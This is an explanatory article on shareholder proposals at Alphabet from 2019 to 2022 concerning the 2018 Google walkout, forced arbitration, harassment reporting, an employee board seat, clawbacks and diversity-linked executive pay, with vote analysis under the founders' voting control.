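# Shareholder proposals on whistleblowers, harassment and employee voice at Alphabet, 2019–2022

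## How did the demands of the 2018 Google walkout reach Alphabet's shareholder ballot?

Shareholders of Alphabet Inc., the American company that owns Google, meet once a year to elect the board of directors and vote on other business. Some weeks before the meeting, Alphabet sends them a proxy statement, a document listing every item on the ballot. A US securities rule, Rule 14a-8, lets investors add their own requests to the company, known as shareholder proposals. Between 2019 and 2022, investors used these proposals to press Alphabet over its treatment of workers. They raised harassment, pay and forced arbitration, meaning contract terms that send workers' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also asked for an employee on the board and, after AI ethics researchers left Google in 2020 and 2021, for better protection of whistleblowers. None of the proposals passed. Several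 of them trace back to the Google walkout of November 2018.

### The walkout

In late October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had paid large sums to senior men who left after accusations of sexual misconduct. On 1 November staff walked out of Google offices around the world. Investors whose proposal appears in Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019) wrote that about 20,000 employees and contractors took part, roughly a fifth of the workforce. They said the trigger was payments of millions of dollars to three executives "despite credible accusations of sexual misconduct".

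The organisers published five demands, the last in two parts. Google responded with a first set of changes on 8 November and more in February 2019. The table lists the demands and Google's changes alongside the 2019 shareholder proposals on the same subjects, with their ballot numbers.

| Demand | Google's response by spring 2019 | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims | Made arbitration optional for individual harassment and assault claims (November), then stopped requiring it for employment disputes (announced in February) | No. 5, employment practices |
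| End inequity in pay and opportunity | Disclosed the results of a pay equity analysis covering 91% of Google employees | No. 9, gender pay; No. 13, diversity and other metrics in executive pay |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment | Added detail to an internal report on investigations | No. 7, harassment risk |
| Create a safe, anonymous way to report misconduct | Overhauled its reporting channels | None of its own |
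| Have the chief diversity officer answer to the chief executive; put an employee representative on the board | Monthly progress updates from the diversity officer to the chief executive; no board seat | No. 11, employee director |

Another proposal, No. 15, addressed the original grievance, the payouts. It asked for a clawback policy, under which the company could recover or cancel an executive's pay after misconduct.

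Some of these proposals had been raised before the walkout. The investment firm Arjuna Capital was raising gender pay for the fourth year in a row, its managing partner said in the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility's *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019). A Google engineer had presented a version of No. 13 in 2018. The walkout gave such investors a new argument and, in some cases, employees willing to make it. The shareholders who filed the proposals did not coordinate their filings.

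### Getting a request onto the ballot

Only shareholders can file proposals under Rule 14a-8. For the 2019 ballot, they needed to have held at least $2,000 of voting stock for a year. Since 2022, a holder of $2,000 must have kept the stock for three years, though $25,000 still qualifies after one. The filing deadline falls about four months before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement, so after the walkout on 1 November 2018, investors had only weeks to draft a proposal for the following June.

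Employees faced another obstacle. In 2019 the board asked shareholders to add three million Class C shares to Alphabet's employee stock plan. Class C shares carry no vote, and someone who held only those shares could not file a proposal either. Alphabet workers got around this by joining an investment fund, Zevin Asset Management, in filing No. 13.

A company that wants to keep a proposal off its ballot must show that one of the rule's listed exceptions applies. For proposals about staff, the important exception is "ordinary business", because managing a workforce is normally management's job. However, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, have allowed proposals that raise a significant question of social policy. The company must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement, with a copy to the proponent.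 For decades, SEC staff then replied saying whether they agreed. Companies had no legal duty to ask for the staff's view, but *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) explains that both sides generally followed it.

The vote is advisory, so Alphabet's board would not have to act even on a proposal that won 90% of the vote. Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, leaves the running of a company to its directors, and a shareholder resolution that gave them orders could count as improper. Proponents therefore "request" or "urge" action. The SEC has historically accepted non-binding requests as proper business for a shareholder meeting, according to Mondaq's *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals*.

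This is how the system worked from 2019 to 2022, but much of it no longer exists. In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging most exclusion requests, citing a government shutdown and a backlog. For one season, they offered a "no objection" letter to any company that declared it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out. They stopped offering these letters in August 2026. A proponent who disagrees with an exclusion now has to sue, and six did so in the 2026 season. Ballotpedia reported that investor groups also sued the SEC in March 2026 over the change in process. The same article cited a mid-season count by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which found that companies were excluding fewer proposals than before despite the change.

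On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 altogether. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back state law on the subject. ESG Dive reported that Chairman Paul Atkins has also complained that social proposals politicise meetings and take up managers' time. According to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), a set of talking points against the repeal, comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 season. McRitchie objects that the SEC counted savings of about $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on any benefit. As of early December 2026 the rule remains in force. If it is abolished, access to the ballot will depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without asking shareholders.

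### Why the founders decide every result

Alphabet has three kinds of stock. On 22 April 2019, the date that fixed who could vote that year, the numbers looked like this:

| Class | Votes per share | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 299,436,023 | 299,436,023 |
| B | 10 | 46,544,284 | 465,442,840 |
| C | 0 | 348,263,508 | 0 |

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 39,189,224 Class B shares, which carried 391,892,240 votes, or 51% of the total. *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google* (Saldanha, 2020) puts their economic stake at under 13% of the stock. A proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The two founders can therefore defeat any proposal, even if every other shareholder votes for it.

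Investors file anyway. Saldanha's explanation is that a large minority vote tells management what its other shareholders think, and may move it later. But the published percentages hide that minority, because the founders' block sits in every total. A better measure is outside support, an estimate of the share of votes for a proposal once the founders' votes are left out:

**outside support = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against + abstentions − founders' votes)**

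Excluding the founders' votes raises support for the employee-director proposal, No. 11, for example, from 1.8% to 4.3%. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019), the filing with that year's vote counts, lists 11,577,257 votes for, 647,233,858 against and 889,599 abstentions, a total of 659,700,714. (The total omits "broker non-votes", shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions.) Subtracting the founders' 391,892,240 votes leaves 267,808,474, and the votes for the proposal are 4.3% of that.

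The formula assumes that both founders voted all their shares against each proposal. The vote totals for No. 11 nearly prove this. If either founder had not voted, the remaining shareholders could not have cast 659.7 million votes, and the votes in favour plus the abstentions come to far less than either founder's holding. For more popular proposals, the assumption is based on the founders being on a board that opposed them all.

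A second assumption, that everyone except Page and Brin is an outsider, is shakier. It counts even Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive, who had 5.3% of the votes. Excluding the Class B shares of all directors and executives, on the guess that they also voted against, raises estimated outside support for No. 11 only to 5.3%. For No. 4, which asked for one vote per share, it raises the estimate from 74% to 91%. The estimates of outside support are therefore best read as cautious, especially for the proposals that did better. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) shows the same pattern, with support for one share, one vote rising from 31% to an estimated 96% when every Class B share is removed. All ten shareholder proposals failed that year as well.

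### A board seat for an employee

The walkout's demand for an employee representative changed before it reached the ballot. CtW Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, filed a resolution asking the board to nominate an "Employee Representative Director" for election at the 2020 annual meeting. The nominee would be a current Alphabet employee below executive rank, which excluded contractors, who had also joined the walkout. Staff could suggest candidates but not elect them. The board's nominating committee would choose from the suggestions, the full board would make the nomination, and shareholders would vote. If the director stopped being a non-executive employee, the resolution asked the board to appoint a replacement.

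CtW argued that a director who worked inside the company would foresee workplace problems that put the business at risk. Alphabet's own annual report listed trouble recruiting, keeping or motivating employees as a threat to growth, and the company had plenty of that trouble in 2018. Besides the walkout, employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew, and had written an open letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. CtW also cited harassment scandals at Wynn Resorts, Fox News and CBS to show how much a bad culture could cost a company.

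The board's opposing statement gave two main reasons to vote against the proposal. It said that directors need exceptional leadership experience, and that the board considers whether candidates have been chief executive or chief financial officer of a public company. It also said that employees could already be heard through company-wide meetings where leaders take questions, quarterly reports from senior vice presidents on goals met and missed, and staff surveys that reach the board. The board added that Google had reviewed its harassment, pay and transparency policies "in response to the sentiments of employees".

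Neither case is very strong. The experience test rules out almost all ordinary employees, yet the board did not apply it to all its own nominees. John Hennessy, the chairman, had been a university president, and John Doerr and Ram Shriram came from venture capital. The feedback channels existed before November 2018, yet 20,000 people still walked out that month. Policies then changed without an employee director, but only because employees walked out.

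CtW showed that culture is a serious risk, but not that having one employee on a board reduces it. It gave no example of a company where such a director had prevented a scandal. The design also left it unclear whom the director would represent, since a board that staff distrusted would have made the final choice.

Outside investors sided with the board. The proposal had only 4.3% outside support, so it would have lost even without the founders' voting control. Vanguard, BlackRock and Fidelity each held more than 16 million Class A votes, and the proposal drew fewer than 12 million votes in all, so none of the three can have voted all its shares for it.

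The idea returned in 2022 in a milder form. The new resolution asked for a policy that the initial list of board candidates include some non-management employees, but no longer asked for a nominee. It appears in PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, part of an investor network's database. The proponents compared the policy to the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview minority candidates for head coach. This was a clever choice because Alphabet already followed a similar practice. By 2019, its nominating committee was asking search firms for lists that included women and people of colour.

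The proponents also updated the record of unrest with protests in 2019 over work with immigration agencies and the treatment of contract workers, and a 2020 petition by more than 1,000 workers against dealings with police departments. They added unfair labour practice charges from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces workers' right to organise, after Alphabet fired some of the participants. Their new research evidence was a 2020 study linking formal control rights for workers to higher investment and more women on boards. It fits less well because a place on a list of candidates confers no control rights.

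The board again recommended a vote against the proposal. In January 2022 it had assigned the subject to existing directors by giving its compensation committee more oversight of workplace environment and corporate culture, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022). The proposal won 2.55% of the vote, so asking for less had gained the proponents very little. If the founders supplied about the same share of the votes as in 2019, outside support was roughly 6%.

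### The meeting of 19 June 2019

An investor who files a shareholder proposal must present it or send someone else to do so. Otherwise, the company need not hold the vote. An investor with a proposal on the ballot could therefore give its speaking slot to a Google worker, who could address the company's leaders directly.

Several employees spoke for shareholder proposals at Alphabet's 2019 meeting in Sunnyvale, California. Irene Knapp, who had worked at Google for more than four years, presented No. 13 for an investor (Roll Call, *Google workers, labor advocates confront parent Alphabet over practices*). Max Kapczynski, who worked at Alphabet's life sciences business, Verily, spoke for the proposal on employment practices. He wanted Alphabet to end forced arbitration in its "Other Bets" too, the businesses outside Google that included Verily. "Coming here today wasn't easy," he said, and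 he pointed out that his employer could dismiss him at any time (Abril, 2019, *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting*). His worry had some basis, as two organisers of the walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, had recently accused Google of trying to demote them.

A third employee presented No. 14, on search in China, for the lead filer Azzad Asset Management. The proposal was not a walkout demand, but it came out of the same year of protest. About 1,400 employees had signed a letter against Dragonfly, the China search project, and the filers asked Alphabet to publish an assessment of the human rights impact of censored search by 30 October 2019. Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019), a press release from the non-profit that helped develop the proposal, does not name the presenter. It includes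 the statement for the meeting, written by another employee who also stayed anonymous. The statement begins, "I am a Googler who grew up in China and I am afraid." The writer, a second child under the one-child policy, feared becoming complicit in the abuse of people there and asked the board for a written post-mortem on Dragonfly, like those engineers write after a failure.

In the proxy statement, the board had replied that Google had no plans to launch search in China, that no work was under way and that the team had moved to other projects. It promised human rights checks before launching any new search product. The filers doubted that work had fully stopped and wanted the checks during development, when they could still shape the product. Outside support was 5.3%. The board's assurance may have persuaded many investors that there was nothing left to assess.

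An employee who gave her name as Marie told the executives, "We see these problems because we live them." She is probably the Marie Collins who told Roll Call she had asked about employee representation on the board. Sundar Pichai, then chief executive of Google, attended with finance chief Ruth Porat and senior executive Kent Walker. Porat spoke about greenhouse gas offsets, housing investment in the Bay Area and digital skills training. Neither Abril nor Roll Call reported a direct answer to the employees' complaints. Page, then chief executive of Alphabet, did not attend, and one shareholder called his repeated absence "disgraceful".

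Outside the annual meeting, Silicon Valley Rising, a coalition of unions and activist groups, held a rally with signs calling for good jobs and affordable housing. Its handout backed seven of the shareholder proposals, including the one for an employee director. De Vynck reports in *Alphabet is under pressure from protesters at its annual meeting* that Tibetan, Uighur and Chinese rights activists wanted Google to rule out a return to business in China.

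Roll Call reported that 13 shareholder proposals failed that day, while Abril reported 14. The proxy statement listed 13, numbered 4 to 16, and another shareholder raised a 14th from the floor under a separate procedure in the company's bylaws. It concerned Alphabet's compliance with US sanctions. The executives who held other shareholders' proxies had announced that they would use their discretion to vote against it, and it received 139 votes in favour and 443,132,658 against. If the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8, shareholders may have to raise more proposals this way. A companion amendment would widen management's discretion over such votes unless a shareholder ticks a box to withhold it.

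Alphabet held its 2020, 2021 and 2022 meetings online only. Proponents could still present their resolutions, but employees could no longer confront the executives in person.

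## What did the proposals on harassment, arbitration and secrecy ask for, and what changed?

Google ended forced arbitration for its own staff before shareholders could vote on the subject. In February 2019, three months after the walkout, it announced that current and future employees would no longer have to arbitrate any employment dispute. The change did not cover Alphabet's Other Bets or bind the suppliers that employ part of Google's extended workforce of temporary staff, vendors' staff and contractors.

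Employee protest best explains the February decision. Google made its first concession on arbitration a week after the walkout, and Alphabet told shareholders that Google had then reviewed its conduct policies because of concerns employees raised in late 2018. A shareholder proposal on arbitration had probably reached the company by February, since the filing deadline had passed, but the board did not credit it for the decision.

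### Four practices in one proposal

That proposal was No. 5 on the 2019 ballot. It urged the board to adopt a policy that Alphabet would not engage in any "Inequitable Employment Practice", a term that covered four things:

- forced arbitration of employment-related claims
- non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival
- "no-poaching" pacts, in which companies agree not to recruit each other's staff
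- NDAs that employees must sign to settle a claim of unlawful discrimination or harassment by an Alphabet employee

Alphabet did not print the proponent's name, but the arguments were typical of labour investors. The proponent argued that non-competes, once meant for senior staff with valuable knowledge, had spread to entry-level jobs. They also argued that arbitration and NDAs kept misconduct out of public view, so a harasser could move on to new victims. The proponent got the best local example wrong by accusing Alphabet of a no-poaching pact "with Apple and Google", since Google is Alphabet's subsidiary.

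The board replied that the policy would bring no "incremental value or benefit". That was a fair answer on arbitration, at least for Google's direct employees. The board said that Google's code of conduct already prohibited the misuse of non-competes, but that the company needed them in some cases. It promised to follow competition law on no-poaching, a promise that leaves Alphabet free to make any agreement the law allows. It did not address settlement NDAs, although Google's silence about the accused executives had helped cause the walkout.

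Proposal No. 5 lost, but it won 12.5% of the vote, enough to prevent Alphabet from excluding a repeat proposal for low support. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave out a repeat proposal if the earlier version had been voted on once in the previous five years and had won less than 3% of the votes for and against. The employee-director proposal had won only 1.76%. When CtW Investment Group and the Greater Manchester Pension Fund filed it again, Alphabet's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, notified the SEC in *Shareholder Proposal Submitted by the CtW Investment Group* (2020) that the company intended to exclude it under the 3% rule. The 2020 ballot included a proposal on arbitration but none on an employee director.

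### A harassment report from the political right

No. 7, also on the 2019 ballot, had a very different sponsor, the conservative National Legal and Policy Center. *Shareholder Proposal on Sexual Harassment to be Considered at Alphabet* (2019) announced that the centre's chairman, Peter Flaherty, would present it. The centre accused Alphabet's executives of hypocrisy, saying they had "aggressively allied themselves" with progressive causes while their own employees alleged a serious harassment problem.

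The request itself was modest. Management would review its sexual harassment policies, decide whether it needed more of them, and report its findings by 31 December 2019. The sponsor suggested several things the report might include:

- how many people the company had dismissed or otherwise disciplined
- the number and total cost of harassment settlements, with the seniority of the accused and the general nature of the offences
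- ways to tie executive pay to a reduction in harassment
- how well recruitment achieved "ideological, political, religious and geographical diversity"

The last item has little to do with harassment and reflects a common conservative complaint that Google's staff all think alike. But it was only a suggestion, and an investor who disliked it could still want the settlement figures. The walkout's organisers had also demanded a public report on harassment, so the conservative group and the protesters wanted much the same thing in that respect.

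The board replied that since November 2018 Google had moved its reporting channels to one site, allowed a support person in investigations, offered longer counselling and expanded its training. Google had also promised to publish its harassment policy and put more detail into its annual Investigations Report. These were real changes, but the Investigations Report went to employees, and No. 7 asked for a report to shareholders. The board gave no figures for dismissals or settlements and did not explain why investors should go without them. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since Google was already summarising its investigations for staff.

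### The 2020 request for figures

The next year's proposal, No. 6 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020), asked the board to report on contract terms that required "direct and contract employees" to arbitrate. The report would give the proportion of the workforce under such terms, the number of arbitration claims started in the previous calendar year and the number decided in the employee's favour. It would also describe any changes Alphabet made because of a new California law against requiring arbitration as a condition of employment.

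Alphabet again did not name the proponent. Whole sentences match No. 5, which suggests the same drafter wrote both. The proponent mainly objected that Alphabet had refused in 2019 to extend Google's new policy to businesses such as Verily and to contract workers. The proponent also argued that arbitration can protect a repeat offender, because the employee's lawyer may be unable to use what they learned in a confidential case to find other victims.

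This time the board added that "a number of" Other Bets no longer required arbitration of any employment dispute, and that Alphabet had removed the requirement from its direct agreements with the extended workforce. The board said Alphabet did not control all of the contracts between suppliers and their own staff, but had told suppliers about its policy and encouraged them to consider a change.

The board did not answer the proposal's questions about which Other Bets had changed, how many workers still had to arbitrate, and how often employees won. It also did not mention the California law. The missing win rate matters most, because the two sides disagreed about whether arbitration is fair. The board said arbitration could resolve disputes "quickly and fairly", while the proponent said it favoured companies. The win rate would not have settled the argument, since weak claims also lose in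 court, but it would have given investors some evidence.

The 2019 proposal may have helped persuade some Other Bets to change their arbitration terms, though nothing in the board's reply shows that it did. The proposal had asked for the change, and a Verily employee had argued for it in person at the annual meeting. But employees had also been campaigning for it since the walkout, and Google's own change had made the remaining contracts look odd.

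### The settlement of September 2020

Less than four months after No. 6 failed, Alphabet settled a group of shareholder lawsuits over its handling of sexual harassment. These were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. The settlement did more than any of the proposals had:

- **Arbitration:** Alphabet extended the end of forced arbitration for harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims to all its companies.
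- **Secrecy:** It agreed to limit confidentiality restrictions in harassment and discrimination cases.
- **Oversight:** It set up an advisory council on diversity, equity and inclusion, made up of senior executives and outside experts. Every Alphabet company also had to review its policies each year against a set of five principles.
- **Money:** It committed $310 million over up to ten years to diversity and inclusion programmes. A later shareholder proposal rounded this to $300 million.

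The lawsuits are the best explanation for the change at the remaining Other Bets. Shareholders had asked for it in 2019 and complained about the refusal in 2020, but the founders had enough votes to defeat them both times. Those votes couldn't protect the company in court, where a judge could order changes and directors risked personal liability. Alphabet later said the 2020 reforms had "incorporated input from both employees and stockholders", though the stockholders' input included the lawsuits.

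The effect on secrecy is less clear. According to Alphabet, the company committed to "continuing to allow" employees who settled sexual harassment claims to disclose the facts. If so, the settlement turned an existing practice into a promise. California had also restricted secrecy about sexual harassment in many settlements since 2019, so staff there already had some of the same protection by law.

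### The 2022 proposal on concealment clauses

Whistle Stop Capital, acting for clients, returned to secrecy in 2022 with proposal No. 10. It asked for a public report on the risks to Alphabet of using "concealment clauses" in the context of harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts. The term covered any arbitration, non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement that limited what employees or contractors could say about such acts. (A non-disparagement agreement bars someone from criticising the company.)

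Whistle Stop accepted that Alphabet needed confidentiality to protect trade secrets, but argued that harassment is not a trade secret. It also argued that secrecy leaves investors unable to judge a company's culture until a scandal breaks. Its example was Pinterest, which for years required employees who settled discrimination claims to stay silent, then paid $22.5 million to settle with a former executive and faced a lawsuit from its shareholders. The proposal also cited studies linking a good workplace culture or a diverse workforce to higher returns. These studies are weaker support, because successful companies may find it easier to keep their staff happy.

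The board's reply was much more specific than in 2019. It said that Google's employment, severance and settlement agreements did not prohibit anyone from disclosing the facts behind a harassment or discrimination claim, and it quoted the relevant terms. The severance and settlement clause is fairly strong, since it lets people disclose the facts "underlying your claim" for harassment, discrimination or retaliation. As worded, though, it protects the person who made the claim but not a colleague who saw what happened.

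The clause from the employment agreement offers less, because it only preserves rights to discuss working conditions "as protected by applicable law", which employees already had. The board also quoted only Google's agreements, although the proposal concerned all of Alphabet, and it did not say what contractors had to sign. A report could have provided this missing information.

The board's accounts of arbitration also differ slightly. In 2022 it wrote that "we" had announced the end of forced arbitration in February 2019, and the proxy statement defines "we" as Alphabet and its subsidiaries. In 2020, however, the board had said that only some of Alphabet's other businesses had followed Google.

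### How investors voted

| Proposal | Share of the vote | Outside support (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, No. 5: policy against four employment practices | 12.4% | 30% |
| 2019, No. 7: report on harassment policies | 17.5% | 43% |
| 2020, No. 6: report on forced arbitration | 16.1% | 42% |
| 2022, No. 10: report on concealment clauses | 11.9% | 34% |

The percentages here count abstentions, so No. 5 comes out slightly below the 12.5% used for the 3% rule. The outside-support estimates for 2020 and 2022 assume that the founders still had the 391.9 million votes they held in 2019. A figure from 2022 supports this assumption. Open MIC, in *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*, put independent support for another proposal at 64.3%. That proposal received 134.7 million votes in favor, which implies about 209 million independent votes in total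 and leaves about 392 million for the founders.

All four proposals did far better than the employee-director proposal, and No. 7 may have won over most outside shareholders. Its support rises to about 53% if all directors' and executives' Class B shares are excluded, not just the founders'. No. 7 opened with an attack on progressive executives, but its sponsor's politics do not seem to have put many investors off. Alphabet had not printed the sponsor's name, however. It did so in 2022, when the same group's proposal on government requests to remove online content won just 0.4% of the vote. Investors probably cared more about the request than about who was making it.

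No. 5 may have lost votes because it bundled several demands. An investor who objected to settlement NDAs but thought some non-competes reasonable had to accept or reject the whole package. The 2020 proposal dropped everything except arbitration, asked for a report instead of a ban, and received more support. Some large investors still opposed it. According to its voting record, NBIM, which manages Norway's oil fund, voted against No. 6 and for equal voting rights at the same meeting.

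Support for No. 10 was lower, perhaps because the settlement and the contract language quoted by the board had reassured shareholders. The racial equity audit received 64.3% support at the same meeting, so investors had not turned against social proposals in general.

### What the law added

The California arbitration law raised in No. 6 had little effect. A federal court blocked it at the start of 2020, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that federal arbitration law overrode it. The California law therefore cannot explain Alphabet's changes, which the company had begun before the state passed it.

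California had more success limiting secrecy. Its Silenced No More Act, signed in October 2021 and in force from January 2022, extended the state's limits on settlement NDAs, which had covered sexual harassment and sex discrimination, to all workplace harassment and discrimination. It also restricted similar terms in employment and severance agreements. Parties can still keep the settlement amount secret.

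This California law probably explains why the clause that the board quoted in 2022 was so broad. In September 2020, Alphabet's commitment covered sexual harassment and related retaliation. By April 2022, Google's clause covered all workplace harassment and discrimination, including "the failure to prevent" them, and its list of subjects followed the statute almost word for word. Whistle Stop's proposal reached the ballot after the law took effect. Its remaining argument was for consistency, since the rules for Alphabet's workers outside California varied by state.

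Congress passed two laws on these issues in 2022. In March, the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act gave people with such claims the right to go to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. Members of both parties had introduced an early version in December 2017, and the proponent of No. 5 had cited it. In December, the Speak Out Act made NDAs and non-disparagement terms signed before a dispute arose unenforceable in sexual harassment and assault cases. It does not affect NDAs signed later as part of a settlement.

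The arbitration act covers only sexual harassment and assault claims. It changed little for Google's direct employees, because Google had already given up forced arbitration, though the act stopped it from bringing the practice back for these claims. The act mattered more to suppliers' staff. Alphabet had only encouraged suppliers to change their contracts, while the act overrode those contracts whether or not the supplier agreed. A supplier can still require its workers to arbitrate other claims, such as one over unpaid wages.

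## What did the proposals on pay ask for, and did executive pay change?

Executive pay at Alphabet changed in one way that shareholders had asked for. In 2022 the company introduced a bonus for senior Google executives that depended partly on environmental and social goals, an idea investors had wanted it to study since 2018. The board turned down a request for a policy to recover pay after misconduct, which most outside shareholders seem to have supported. It also turned down a request to report the company-wide pay gap between men and women.

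### Recovering pay after misconduct

Proposal No. 15 of 2019 came closest to the grievance behind the walkout, Google's payouts to executives accused of sexual misconduct. (In a press release, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, ICCR (2019), called it number 7, but on the ballot No. 7 was the harassment report.) The proponents urged the board's compensation committee to adopt a clawback policy. The committee would consider recovering a senior executive's incentive pay if two conditions held:

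- Misconduct had led to a material violation of the law or of Alphabet's policies, and had done the company significant financial or reputational harm.
- The executive had committed the misconduct, or had failed in a responsibility to manage or monitor conduct or risks.

Creating a hostile work environment could count as a violation. Under the second condition, an executive who ignored complaints about a deputy could also lose pay. The policy would cover money already paid and awards Alphabet still controlled.

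Even when both conditions held, the committee could decide to recover nothing. This discretion made the proposal easier for cautious investors to support but also weakened it. Google had chosen to pay the departing executives, so a policy that left the choice with the board might not have changed the outcome. The proponents did not ask the committee to tell shareholders what it decided. The policy would also have applied only to future cases and only to "incentive compensation", which does not clearly include the severance pay that had angered staff.

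The board objected to the proposal's "vague and subjective standards". Words like "significant" can be read in different ways, but the board's own committee would have interpreted them. Alphabet's existing rule was no more precise. Under that rule, a breach of the code of conduct "may result in" discipline, including dismissal and the loss of unvested stock.

The board's better argument was that it could cancel unvested stock. Alphabet pays its executives mainly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. If an executive receives $40 million of stock that vests in equal parts over four years and is dismissed after three, they forfeit the last $10 million but keep the other $30 million and any cash bonuses. If the misconduct comes to light only after the executive has left with everything vested, there is nothing to forfeit. In both cases, a clawback could recover pay the executive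 had already received.

The proposal won 24.6% of the vote and an estimated 61% support among outside shareholders. Excluding the Class B shares of all directors and executives raises the estimate to about three-quarters. The proposal would probably have passed if the founders' votes had not been counted.

The board also pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already lets the SEC recover incentive pay from a chief executive or chief financial officer. But the SEC can do so only when misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, and harassment scandals rarely lead to restatements.

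The law on recovering executive pay has since become stricter, though not in the way the proponents wanted. In October 2022 the SEC adopted a clawback rule that Congress had ordered in 2010. Since December 2023, companies listed on Nasdaq, including Alphabet, have needed a policy for recovering excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers after an accounting restatement, whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results, share price or shareholder return, but not stock that vests simply because an executive stays. It does not require companies to recover pay because of harassment.

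The governance research firm Boardroom Alpha lists clawback policies among the safeguards in Alphabet's 2026 pay programme. The SEC rule is enough to explain these policies, so they are not evidence that the board came to support the 2019 proposal.

### Linking pay to diversity and sustainability

The campaign to change the criteria for executive bonuses began before the walkout. In June 2018 the investment firm Zevin asked the compensation committee to report on whether it could build sustainability measures, including diversity among senior executives, into the chief executive's incentive plan. But Larry Page, then chief executive, took a salary of $1 a year and no stock awards, so he had no incentive pay to adjust.

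Zevin Asset Management's *Shareholder Proposal Number 8* (2018), a letter to other shareholders, made a stronger case for more accountability than for using executive pay to achieve it. The letter reported that women's share of Google's workforce had risen only from 30% to 31% in four years. Google's top 31 executives in 2016 included four women and one person of colour from an underrepresented group. The letter also cited a count by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis in which 44% of large companies tied some executive pay to a sustainability measure, up from 29% in 2010. This showed that such pay links were feasible, but not that they worked. The letter's studies linking sustainability to profits don't establish that sustainability raises profits, since profitable companies can more easily afford such programmes.

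Irene Knapp, the Google engineer who would speak again in 2019, presented the proposal for Zevin. Bloomberg's *Google Employees Seek Diversity Pay Link in Rare Annual Meeting Move* (2018) called it highly unusual for staff even to comment at an annual meeting. Meyer (2018) reported in *Google Employees and Investors Joined Forces to Demand More Diversity* that Knapp told shareholders the lack of leadership on diversity had "left many of us feeling unsafe and unable to do our work". Some employees who supported diversity efforts had faced harassment after their personal details appeared on far-right websites, and they blamed colleagues for leaking them. The proposal lost, but Knapp told the Associated Press (2018) afterwards, "I very much felt heard by stockholders."

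In 2019 the proponents widened the request from the chief executive to senior executives. They also asked about vesting conditions, which made sense because Alphabet pays mostly in stock. They then kept the wording of the request the same for three years but updated the supporting evidence to cover the latest unrest at Google.

| Year | Proposal | Main new evidence | Share of the vote | Outside support (estimated) |
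|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No. 8 | Harassment of diversity supporters | 8.7% | 21% |
| 2019 | No. 13 | The walkout | 9.7% | 24% |
| 2020 | No. 9 | The disbanded AI ethics council | 13.1% | 34% |
| 2021 | No. 6 | Timnit Gebru's departure | 12.2% | 32% |

The 2018 and 2020 estimates again use the founders' 2019 votes. The 2021 result comes from *Alphabet ties executive bonuses to ESG goals*, an account by Praxis Mutual Funds, a co-filer. The estimate beside it assumes the founders cast the same share of the votes as in 2020.

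The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a handful of Google employees helped write the 2019 version. That may explain why it was unusually broad. It covered the walkout's unmet demands, the low pay of Silicon Valley's subcontracted cleaners and cafeteria workers, and rising housing costs near Alphabet's offices. It also included the more relevant figure that only 17 of Alphabet's top 290 managers in 2017 were people of colour from underrepresented groups.

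The 2020 version still cited the walkout and added the AI ethics council, a group of outside advisers that Google set up in March 2019 to comment on difficult uses of its technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, accusing her of anti-trans and anti-immigrant views. Google disbanded the council after about a week. The episode showed that management had misjudged its staff, but it was a weak argument for diversity bonuses because the dispute concerned an outside adviser's opinions, not whom Google hired or promoted.

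By 2021 the proposal no longer mentioned the walkout. The proponents instead cited Gebru, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, who said that Google had fired her after she criticised its approach to inclusive hiring and bias in AI systems. Her complaint was much closer to the subject of the proposal than the walkout had been.

The proponents also had a better argument about timing, because in 2020 Sundar Pichai, by then Alphabet's chief executive, had set a goal of raising the representation of underrepresented groups in leadership by 30% by 2025. The company now had a target it could tie to pay, and the proponents asked how it would hold executives to that target.

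Each year the board gave much the same answer, describing Alphabet's environmental and diversity work and saying that the compensation committee already considered top executives' performance against "these types of strategic goals". If the committee was already doing this, a feasibility report should have been easy to write. The board did not say how much weight the committee gave these goals or whether any executive had ever lost money for missing one, so shareholders could not tell whether the practice made any difference.

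### The bonus

In his letter at the front of Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021), board chair John Hennessy announced that the company intended to introduce a bonus in 2022 for members of Google's senior executive team. The bonus would depend "in part" on how well they supported environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals.

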